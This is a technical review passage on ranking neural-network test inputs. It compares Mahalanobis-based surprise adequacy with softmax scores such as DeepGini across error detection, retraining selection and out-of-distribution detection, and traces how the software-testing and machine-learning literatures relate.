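*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* compares surprise scores with scores that use only the softmax output. One of these is DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

Here p₁ to p_C are the network's probabilities for the C classes. If two classes have 50% each, the score is 0.5, and if they have 98% and 2%, it is about 0.04. An even simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability.

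Weiss and Tonella measured each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If n is the number of inputs, the formula is

APFD = 1 − (average position of the misclassified inputs) / n + 1 / (2n).

Suppose two of ten inputs are misclassified and a score ranks them first and fourth. Their average position is 2.5, so the APFD is 80%. Random order gives about 50%, and the best possible order, with the two errors first and second, gives 90%.

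The "corrupted" test sets contain the ordinary inputs plus versions with realistic damage, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. The table gives the average APFD, in per cent, over 100 networks per dataset.

| Test set | PC-MDSA | DeepGini | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 89.86 | 98.22 | 98.22 |
| Handwritten digits, corrupted | 68.64 | 87.80 | 88.09 |
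| Clothing | 64.34 | 86.35 | 86.42 |
| Clothing, corrupted | 64.29 | 72.36 | 72.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.13 | 70.89 | 70.81 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 52.98 | 68.90 | 68.79 |
| Film reviews | 65.78 | 73.52 | 73.52 |
| Film reviews, corrupted | 64.14 | 68.93 | 68.93 |

PC-MDSA beat random order on every test set, but both softmax scores beat PC-MDSA by 4.8 to 22.1 percentage points. PC-MMDSA, which divides each class into clusters, scored 48.90% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than random order.

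The figures for different datasets are not directly comparable, because the best possible APFD is 1 − e/2, where e is the share of misclassified inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 31% of ordinary images, so even a perfect order would reach only about 85%. The AUROC for separating wrong from right answers does not have this ceiling. It follows from the APFD as

AUROC = (APFD − e/2) / (1 − e).

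For CIFAR-10, this gives roughly 59% for PC-MDSA and 80% for DeepGini. For the clothing images, about 10% of which the networks misclassified, it gives 66% and 90%. PC-MDSA therefore provides some information about errors, but much less than the network's own output does.

DeepGini and the highest softmax probability did equally well in the statistical tests. Their results had to match on film reviews, because there are only two classes. If the highest probability is p, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 50% to 100%, so both scores rank the reviews in the same order.

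DSA also beat PC-MDSA on all eight test sets. This may be because DSA compares each input with other classes, though it also differs from PC-MDSA in using single neighbours instead of a mean and covariance.

The softmax scores were also faster to compute. They took one to three seconds per test set, essentially the time needed to run the network. PC-MDSA took about a minute on the digits and clothing and two minutes on CIFAR-10, but only three seconds on the film reviews.

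Feng and colleagues had used adversarial images as the difficult inputs, which favours the softmax scores. Many attacks stop changing an image once a wrong class narrowly overtakes the right one. This leaves the probabilities spread out, and DeepGini measures that spread. Weiss and Tonella therefore used corrupted images instead. DeepGini's APFD on the digits was more than ten points lower than in the earlier result but still far above PC-MDSA's.

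The comparison covers small images and short texts. The study's "MDSA" is always the per-class version without normalised traces, so the results do not show how Mahalanobis++ or the relative distance would rank errors. Those corrections may measure novelty better, but an input close to both its class mean and a decision boundary would still get a low distance.

### A newer comparison on fine-tuned networks

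*MetaSel*, a more recent study, compares MDSA with stronger competitors at smaller labelling budgets, on networks adapted to new conditions. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) trained four networks on ordinary images, then fine-tuned copies on corrupted images, using seven types of corruption at three levels of severity. They excluded cases where fine-tuning could not produce an accurate network, which left 68 fine-tuned networks.

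The table describes the set-up and gives the time in seconds for ranking a whole test set.

| Dataset | Network | Fine-tuning images | MDSA | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 6,000 | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| Clothing | LeNet5 | 12,000 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 10,000 | 2.98 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet152 | 20,000 | 48.32 | 25.58 |

MDSA was nearly as fast as the softmax score on the digit and clothing datasets and took about twice as long on CIFAR-100, so its running time is a much weaker argument against it here than in the earlier study. The two studies' timings come from different computers and may not include the same preparation.

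Abbasishahkoo and colleagues focused on budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set. For each, they measured test relative coverage (TRC), the number of errors among the selected inputs divided by the largest number that a selection of that size could contain. Suppose a network misclassifies 800 of 10,000 images. At a 1% budget, the tester labels 100 images, and finding 70 errors gives a TRC of 0.70. At a 10% budget, the tester labels 1,000 images but can find at most 800 errors, so finding 400 gives a TRC of 0.50.

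APFD measures how well a score orders the whole test set, whereas TRC depends only on the inputs that the tester can label. A score could be mediocre overall and still rank many errors at the very top, so MDSA might have done better on TRC.

At the middle level of severity, the comparison covered 23 networks and four budgets, or 92 combinations. The new method, MetaSel, came first or tied for first in all of them. MDSA was one of ten existing methods in the comparison, and neither it nor LSA nor DSA ever came second. The softmax scores came second in six combinations, and more elaborate methods came second in the other 86. One of these, a meta-model that combines the network's uncertainty with disagreement among several separately trained copies, came second 43 times.

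Abbasishahkoo and colleagues plot the TRC of MDSA but do not list the values, so its rank is clearer than how much worse it performed. They report that DSA was the best of the three surprise scores, as in the 2022 study.

The set-up probably puts a measure of novelty at a disadvantage. Each network was fine-tuned on the type of corruption in its test images, so these images should no longer be very unusual. Most of the remaining errors may come from images that are hard to tell apart, not from unfamiliar ones. The result could be different for a network facing a new type of corruption. However, Weiss and Tonella tested networks that had not trained on the corruption, and PC-MDSA still did worse than the softmax scores on corrupted images.

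Novelty can still help predict errors when combined with other features. MetaSel is a small network that learns to predict errors from the class scores of the original and fine-tuned networks, the differences between those scores, and whether the two networks predict the same label. It also receives an ODIN score from each network, which measures how well the input fits the training data. In preliminary tests, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that each of these features contributed to the result. ODIN uses softmax probabilities, so a Mahalanobis distance might not contribute as much.

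### Choosing data for retraining

A score that is poor at finding errors could still be good at finding training data. Ambiguous images are likely to cause errors, so they are sensible tests, but labelling them and adding them to the training data may improve the network little. Weiss and colleagues recommend giving such images the lowest priority for retraining or leaving them out. Unusual images could be more useful for retraining because they may contain something that the training data lacked. Mahalanobis distance should therefore be more likely to work for choosing training data than for finding errors.

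Weiss and Tonella tested this by adding selected inputs to the training data and retraining the networks. They compared each score's selection with a random selection of the same size. The table shows the results for corrupted data. It gives the accuracy of random selection in per cent, and the other columns show the gain over it in percentage points.

| Corrupted data | Random selection | PC-MDSA | DeepGini | Highest softmax probability |
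|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.52 | +0.04 | +0.89 | +0.90 |
| Clothing | 75.20 | +0.64 | +1.30 | +1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.66 | +0.36 | +0.57 | +0.42 |
| Film reviews | 81.45 | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |

Of these scores, PC-MDSA gave the largest gain only on the film reviews, where it led by a tenth of a point. On ordinary data, its gains ranged from −0.05 to 0.24 points. Adding data helped more than selecting it better. On the corrupted clothing images, adding randomly selected images raised accuracy from 72.17% to 75.20%, about five times the further gain from selecting them with PC-MDSA.

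In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested whether images with a wide range of surprise scores make better training data than images with a narrow range. They used adversarial images for four classifiers and altered road images for Dave-2, the steering network. They divided the range of scores between a lower and an upper limit into four equal parts, then drew 100 images at random from the lowest part, the lowest two, the lowest three or all four. They trained the networks on these images for five more epochs, or passes through the data, and ran each experiment 20 times.

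By their count, the full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations, each a combination of network, surprise score and type of altered image. Both numbers include three configurations with no results in their table, because they did not use the JSMA attack on CIFAR-100. Among the 63 with results, the full range was best in 36. For MDSA alone, it was best in 14 of 22. If the four ranges were equally good, each would be best in about a quarter of the configurations, so the wider range seems to help.

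The differences are mostly small, as the MDSA results for two of the classifiers show. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the adversarial images before retraining, and after retraining with images from either the lowest quarter of the range or the full range.

| Attack | MNIST: before | MNIST: lowest quarter | MNIST: full range | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: lowest quarter | CIFAR-10: full range |
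|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.29 | 24.16 | 28.61 | 8.01 | 13.65 | 14.18 |
| BIM-A | 0.87 | 95.79 | 95.97 | 0.00 | 31.74 | 34.30 |
| BIM-B | 0.87 | 21.82 | 14.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| JSMA | 9.75 | 73.78 | 75.87 | 2.61 | 34.28 | 36.47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9.66 | 16.41 | 15.87 | 2.32 | 34.70 | 46.30 |

For BIM-A images on MNIST, retraining with 100 adversarial images raised accuracy from below 1% to about 96%, whichever range of surprise scores the images came from. Images from the full range worked clearly better than those from narrower ranges for Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, and clearly worse for BIM-B images on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, retraining with images from the full range lowered accuracy on BIM-A images from 44.36% to 39.86%.

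Drawing images at random from the full range is almost the same as drawing them at random from all available images, which a tester could do without calculating surprise. The only difference is that the full range excludes any images that score above the upper limit. The experiment therefore suggests that leaving out surprising images does some harm, but it does not compare guided selection with random selection or include a group of only the most surprising images. The Hyundai study made both comparisons, and neither high scores nor random choice consistently did better.

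Kim and colleagues caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining, a weaker position than they took in their 2018 paper. In response to the disappointing results, they argue that the score is meant to measure how far an input lies from the training data, and that a distant input isn't necessarily the one that would most improve the network. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for an input to be useful in retraining.

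The second half of that claim fits the evidence better than the first. A new image close to a class boundary can have a low Mahalanobis distance and still help the network place the boundary correctly. Selecting images by softmax uncertainty, which does not use distance, produced larger gains than PC-MDSA on three of the four corrupted datasets. The reply works as a defence of the score as a measure of novelty. But a tester who wants to label fewer inputs needs evidence that novelty predicts errors or improves training, and a softmax score usually did better at both.

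### Inputs outside the task

Weiss and colleagues call an input invalid if it has no true label. A traffic sign shown to an animal classifier is invalid in this sense, so the network's answer cannot count as an ordinary misclassification. Some other researchers call an input invalid if it lies outside the training distribution, even when it clearly belongs to one of the classes. By that definition, a night-time photograph could be invalid even though a developer may need to test the network on it.

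Weiss and colleagues describe a medical network that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. One image shows an implant, which was rare in the training data. An expert should label this image so that developers can add it to the training data. Another image looks familiar but doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, so the network should report probabilities and let the patient decide about further tests. A third file is not an ultrasound image, so the system should refuse to make a prediction and raise an alert.

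A Mahalanobis score would probably be high for the implant and for the wrong kind of file, and low for the ambiguous image. It could flag the first two, but it could not distinguish the one that needs an expert from the one that needs only a refusal. A second, higher threshold would not reliably separate them, because invalid files don't always lie farther out. Müller and Hein found that a detector without normalised traces can accept a plain black image.

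There is also no standard value above which an input is invalid. When Kim and colleagues calculated surprise coverage, they set the upper limit for MDSA by hand for each network, choosing 2,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 6,000 for SVHN and CIFAR-100, and 150 and 130 for the two steering networks. Any input below the limit can fill an empty interval and raise the coverage, whether or not it belongs to the task. On CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 BIM-B images raised MDSA coverage from 37% to 72%. A test suite can gain a lot of coverage from extreme inputs that its users may never meet.

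Testers therefore have a reason to look through the highest-scoring inputs and remove those outside the task before paying for labels. Once the network is in use, nobody can remove such inputs in advance, so a monitor has to catch them. It can first reject inputs whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold, then use the softmax probabilities to select which of the remaining answers a person should review. The order matters because, as Weiss and colleagues point out for medical predictions, users can trust the probabilities only if the input comes from the distribution that the network learned.

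## Did software testing and machine learning arrive at the same tool?

MDSA and the Mahalanobis detector apply nearly the same formula to activation traces. Lee and colleagues published the detector in 2018, and Kim and colleagues cited it when they introduced MDSA in 2020, so the two fields did not arrive at it independently. But the two scores differ in several details, and testers and OOD researchers often want different things from them.

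### The two formulas side by side

The table compares the original detector with MDSA as testers use it on classifiers. For a network without classes, MDSA uses a single mean and covariance and is identical to the marginal distance.

| Element | MDSA | Mahalanobis detector | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | One per class | One for all classes | Yes |
| Class mean | Predicted class | Nearest class | Yes |
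| Form of the score | Distance | Squared distance with a minus sign | Only in sums and averages |
| Layers | One | Several, with learned weights | Yes |
| Input image | Unchanged | Shifted to reduce the distance | Yes |

The first three differences follow from where each group started. Lee and colleagues derived their score from a Gaussian classifier. This classifier makes its own predictions by choosing the class with the nearest mean, and it matches softmax only if all classes share a covariance matrix. Kim and colleagues wanted a faster replacement for LSA and kept LSA's practice of comparing each input with the training traces of its predicted class.

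The two scores would rank inputs identically, apart from the reversed sign, and have the same AUROC if every class had the same covariance, the network always predicted the class with the nearest mean, and the detector used one layer and unadjusted images. Real networks can violate the first two conditions, and the 2018 detector violates the third.

### The log-determinant that MDSA omits

If the traces of class c are Gaussian, the logarithm of their density at the trace a is

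log p(a | c) = −½ D_c² − ½ log det Σ_c − (d/2) log 2π,

where D_c is the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean and d is the number of neurons. The determinant, det Σ_c, measures how widely the class is spread. For uncorrelated neurons it is the product of their variances. MDSA uses only D_c, so it ignores the determinant.

Suppose a layer has one neuron and the data has two classes of equal size. The neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 4 for class B. One input has an activation 2 above the mean of A, and the network predicts A. Another has an activation 8 above the mean of B, and the network predicts B.

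| Measure | Input in class A | Input in class B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the class mean | 2 | 8 |
| MDSA | 2 | 2 |
| Distance with a tied covariance | 0.69 | 2.74 |
| Density | 0.0540 | 0.0135 |
| Log density | −2.92 | −4.31 |

Both inputs are two standard deviations from their class mean, so MDSA gives them the same score. Their log densities differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, because class B is four times as wide. Under a tied covariance, the log-determinant is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Lee and colleagues can therefore describe their distance as a measure of log density, at least within their own model, but that description would be wrong for MDSA.

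The omission matters more in a large layer. If a layer has 128 neurons that are independent within each class, and each neuron's standard deviation is four times as large in class B as in class A, the log-determinant alone lowers the log density in B by about 177. Among normal inputs of one class, the log density has a standard deviation of 8. Density would therefore rank practically every normal input of class B as more unusual than every normal input of class A, while MDSA would give the two classes the same range of scores.

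MDSA leaves out the log-determinant, which can be an advantage for a monitor. In the one-neuron example, rejecting inputs with an MDSA above 2 rejects 4.6% of the normal inputs in each class. Rejecting inputs with a density below 0.054 also rejects 4.6% of class A, but 27% of class B. The full density is the right quantity for deciding which class an input belongs to, but leaving out the log-determinant is reasonable when the network has already chosen a class and the monitor checks whether the input is typical of it.

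### Predicted class or nearest class

Suppose a network labels a photograph of an ordinary dog as a cat, and the activation trace is at a distance of 6 from the cat mean and 2 from the dog mean. A score that uses the predicted class is 6, and one that uses the nearest class is 2. An OOD detector should accept the photograph because dogs are in the training data, but a tester wants to find it because the network has mislabelled it.

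The choice affects the score only when the network's predicted class differs from the class with the nearest mean. Lee and colleagues report that their ResNet for CIFAR-10 classified 93.61% of test images correctly with softmax and 94.13% with the nearest mean, so both methods must be correct, and therefore agree, on at least 87.7% of the images. For the 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the accuracies were 68.69% and 63.32%, so agreement is guaranteed on only 32% of the images, although the true share is probably much higher.

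Combining the nearest-class rule with per-class covariances creates a further problem, because measuring distance in each class's own standard deviations makes widely spread classes seem closer. Suppose class A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. An activation of 2.3 is 2.3 standard deviations from A but only 1.9 from B, so the rule picks B, even though A's density there is 1.8 times B's. Adding the log-determinant of each class's covariance to its squared distance corrects the error. MDSA avoids it by using the class the network predicts.

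### Squares, layers and adjusted images

Squaring distances preserves their order but can change the order of their averages. The Hyundai pipeline averages pixel scores to score each image. If one image has two pixels with distances of 3 and 3, and another has two with distances of 1 and 4.5, the first has the higher average distance (3 compared with 2.75), but the second has the higher average squared distance (10.6 compared with 9).

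Squaring the distance also changes surprise coverage, the share of equal-width score intervals that a test suite fills. Four inputs with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fill all four intervals between 0 and 4, so coverage is 100%. Their squared distances are 1, 4, 9 and 16. Because 1 and 4 both fall into the lowest of the four intervals between 0 and 16, coverage drops to 75%.

Lee and colleagues' test with house numbers showed that the extra layers and the input adjustment can matter much more than any of this. A tester could add both to MDSA, but would lose some of the speed that motivated it. Many later OOD papers use a version of the detector without either addition, which is closer to MDSA than the 2018 original was.

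### OOD researchers also use per-class covariances

A tied covariance does not reliably distinguish the two communities' methods. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted Lee and colleagues' detector to road images a year before MDSA appeared, using a separate covariance matrix for each class. The adapted detector also calculates a separate class mean for each position in the image, so it compares a road pixel with road pixels in the same place in the training images. Its score is the smallest distance to any class.

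The 2019 method shrinks the labels to match the grid of features, whereas the Hyundai pipeline enlarges the grid to match the labels. The 2019 method also replaces the logistic regression with a rescaling of the distances to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) likewise estimates a covariance for each class and uses the distance as an OOD score for each pixel.

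The closest match to MDSA is the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020). It picks the class with the highest softmax probability and calculates the Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean, using that class's covariance. Unlike MDSA, it uses the class scores just before softmax instead of a hidden layer, and it converts the squared distance into a probability with the chi-squared distribution. The paper credits Lee and colleagues with suggesting this distance.

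MDSA's combination of a per-class covariance and the predicted class therefore appeared in both the software testing and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection literatures in the same year. Almost the same code could compute a tester's surprise score and an OOD researcher's score on the same network.

### A common ancestor

Both lines of work also draw on an older detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman and colleagues detected adversarial images using a kernel density estimate of the activations, calculated separately for each class with kernels of the same width in every direction. In 2023, Kim and colleagues described LSA as an extension of this work. If the two scores used the same kernels, they would rank inputs in exactly opposite orders, because the density estimate measures normality and LSA measures surprise.

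As a baseline, Lee and colleagues combined the same kernel density with the highest softmax probability. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for detecting adversarial images on the ResNet for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Kernel density and softmax | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.21 | 99.94 |
| BIM | 82.28 | 99.57 |
| DeepFool | 81.07 | 91.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.93 | 95.84 |

The Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. It also used several layers and adjusted the images, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the distance itself.

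Machine learning researchers replaced a kernel density with a Mahalanobis distance in 2018 because it detected abnormal inputs better, and software testers did the same in 2020 because it was faster. The two groups also used some of the same software. Lee and colleagues calculated the kernel density with code that Xingjun Ma and colleagues had released for their work on local intrinsic dimensionality, and Kim and colleagues based their adversarial attack implementation partly on the same group's framework.

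Lee and colleagues criticised the earlier detectors for relying on Euclidean distance. This applies less to LSA, because the usual software gives each bump the shape of the whole training cloud. Kim and colleagues set the bump width by Scott's rule, which makes each bump n^(−1/(d+4)) times as wide as the cloud, for n traces of d neurons. With 5,000 traces of 128 neurons, the factor is 0.94. Bumps that wide blur any separate clumps within the cloud. In a large layer, LSA may therefore behave much like a Mahalanobis distance, which could help explain why it often ranks inputs much as MDSA does.

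### Which earlier work did the testers cite?

When Kim and colleagues introduced MDSA, they named two earlier uses of the Mahalanobis distance. One, which they described as a successful application to OOD inputs, was the detector by Lee and colleagues. The other was a 2012 study by Liparas, Angelis and Feldt, *Applying the Mahalanobis-Taguchi strategy for software defect diagnosis*. The Mahalanobis–Taguchi strategy comes from quality engineering and measures how far an item lies from a reference group of normal items. Robert Feldt also co-wrote the MDSA paper.

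The idea could therefore have come from either source or from both. Kim and colleagues call the distance "a natural choice" for summarising the training traces and cite a general introduction to it from chemometrics, the statistics of chemical data. They don't say which work prompted them to use it or why their formula differs from Lee and colleagues'. They knew of the detector, because they cite it, but that doesn't prove they adapted MDSA from it.

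Both groups also had members at KAIST in South Korea. Kimin Lee and Jinwoo Shin worked on the detector, and Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo worked on the surprise scores. The groups could have been in contact, but sharing a university is no evidence that they were.

The connection is harder to see in the 2023 article. Its abstract proposes judging a test input by its "degree of out-of-distribution-ness", which is close to a definition of an OOD score. However, its 71 references include Mahalanobis's 1936 paper but not the detector of Lee and colleagues. The review of related work has no section on OOD detection and compares surprise adequacy with methods for measuring a network's uncertainty, such as combining the predictions of several separately trained networks. A reader can still find Lee and colleagues through the 2020 paper, which the article cites.

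The omission matters in practice because by 2021 OOD researchers had published the marginal distance and the relative distance, along with evidence that the ordinary distance can fail on near-OOD inputs. Kim and colleagues' 2023 evaluation covers seven networks and many adversarial attacks but compares MDSA only with other surprise scores, so it cannot show whether MDSA works better or worse than the OOD detector it resembles.

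### Do OOD researchers cite surprise adequacy?

There is much less evidence of influence in the other direction. Weiss and colleagues reviewed the papers that had cited the original surprise adequacy paper by January 2021. They found 105 citations on Google Scholar and kept 83 papers after removing invalid entries, duplicates and papers in other languages. Of these, 66 only mentioned surprise adequacy, usually as background, and 15 used it in an experiment.

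Going by the review's descriptions, most of the 15 papers deal with testing, such as choosing inputs to label, predicting robustness or comparing coverage criteria. One proposes a detector for adversarial images, and none appears to propose an OOD detector. But the review did not count OOD papers separately, and it covers only the first two years or so, when MDSA was less than a year old.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues looked at 52 later papers and identified five that studied surprise adequacy directly. One of them, *TestRank* (2021), appeared at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where Lee and colleagues had presented their detector. So surprise adequacy reached machine learning researchers, but *TestRank* used DSA as a baseline for finding misclassified inputs, not for OOD detection.

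This imbalance is unsurprising, because OOD researchers can credit the Mahalanobis distance on activations to Lee and colleagues, who published two years before MDSA. The two driving papers from 2019 and 2020 whose detectors most resemble MDSA both cite Lee and colleagues for it. For OOD researchers, MDSA was a new application of the distance, but its formula added little to what they already had.

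### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

*Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveys 90 papers on testing with few labels, of which 43 come from software engineering, 32 from machine learning and 15 from other fields. The 46 papers on finding inputs that a network gets wrong use 14 different terms for that task. Software engineers call it "test prioritization" or "bug detection", for example, and machine learning researchers call it "failure prediction".

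Hu and colleagues call this task fault detection and define it as an optimisation problem. Given a fixed number of labels, the tester has to choose the inputs on which the network performs worst. Only the order of the scores matters for this task, whereas an OOD detector in operation also needs a threshold that still works on later inputs.

The survey set out to bring the two communities together, but it leaves out papers that only detect OOD samples, because the network may classify such samples correctly. It includes papers that predict errors on OOD data. This rule distinguishes detecting OOD samples from predicting errors.

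The same reasoning counts against MDSA as a testing tool, because MDSA also measures novelty, and a softmax score is usually better at predicting which answers are wrong.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that surprise adequacy can detect OOD inputs, but argue that its goal is to measure and improve the quality of a test set. Their review suggests that researchers seldom use it this way. Of the 15 papers with experiments, seven used surprise adequacy as a baseline. According to Weiss and colleagues, none of these seven proposes a new adequacy criterion, and the papers use surprise adequacy for other purposes, such as choosing inputs. Weiss and colleagues also test how well it detects OOD inputs in their own experiments.

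The two communities may mean different things by "out-of-distribution". *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, on the programme of a software engineering conference in July 2026, compares 15 scores under five types of OOD data: corrupted, adversarial, temporal, natural and label shifts. A label shift usually means that some classes have become more or less common. In all five types, as researchers generally define them, the inputs still belong to classes that the network knows, whereas most OOD benchmarks use images from new classes.

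That study uses 1,640 experimental settings to evaluate how well the scores help testers find faults, estimate a network's performance and guide retraining. Testers have therefore started using OOD data, but their goal is not OOD detection.

### Runtime supervisors

Safety engineers combine the two purposes. They use the term "supervisor" for a monitor that can reject a network's output to prevent errors.

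*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions, not by how well they recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 road images, of which 100 show fog, a condition absent from the training data. It misclassifies 40 of the foggy images and 45 of the 900 clear ones. A perfect fog detector has an AUROC of 100% for OOD detection, but if it is used to discard wrong predictions, it rejects 60 correct ones and misses 45 of the 85 errors.

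In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) test a Mahalanobis score, computed from the Gaussian distribution of the predicted class, as a way to decide which outputs of a segmentation network to reject. They trained three networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on four driving datasets. They report that the score can greatly reduce the risk of misclassification, including on datasets the networks had not seen, but that this requires rejecting some of the pixels.

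"Pixel coverage" here means the share of pixels that the system keeps, and is unrelated to the coverage of a test suite. If a network labels 1,000 pixels and gets 100 wrong, its error rate is 10%. If the supervisor then rejects 200 pixels, 60 of them mislabeled, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate among the remaining pixels falls to 5%. Rejecting 200 pixels at random would also give 80% coverage, but the error rate would stay at about 10%.

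Henriksson and colleagues call their score an OOD score, as machine learning researchers do. It uses the predicted class, as MDSA does, and they check whether high scores coincide with wrong segmentations, as the Hyundai study did. The Hyundai engineers would send a high-scoring image to a person for labelling, while a supervisor would discard the output for a high-scoring pixel before the car acts on it.

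### One borrowed tool, or one formula with two purposes?

The history is the best argument that software testing borrowed the tool from machine learning. Testers took the kernel density behind LSA from a detector of adversarial images, and they cited Lee and colleagues when they replaced it with a Mahalanobis distance. They then tested MDSA on several of the same kinds of attack and with the same measure, AUROC. The one feature that might have set MDSA apart, a covariance matrix for each class, was already in use for OOD detection in 2019.

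The best argument that the two fields had separate purposes is that testers use the scores differently. An OOD detector treats the highest scores as the clearest reason to reject an input. Testers want inputs that are surprising but still relevant, so the highest scores may belong to images they should throw away. Testers also use the scores to describe a whole test suite, as surprise coverage does, and not only to judge single inputs. In 2020, Kim and colleagues also suggested comparing one group of traces with another. They justified using activations by comparing them to the internal state of a running program, an argument that comes from software engineering rather than from work on Gaussian classifiers.

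The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns the formula and the other its use. MDSA's formula is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector's, and the two differ no more than the OOD detectors that share the Mahalanobis name differ from one another. The uses differ, but not strictly by community. Testers also use surprise scores to detect adversarial images, and safety engineers judge OOD scores by the errors they prevent.

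A tester can therefore learn from OOD research how the distance behaves, but has to check whether a correction addresses a problem that MDSA has. Mahalanobis++, for example, reduces differences in spread between classes, which MDSA's per-class covariances already account for. It also removes variation in trace length within a class, which can affect MDSA too. So it might help MDSA, but probably less than it helped the detector with a tied covariance.
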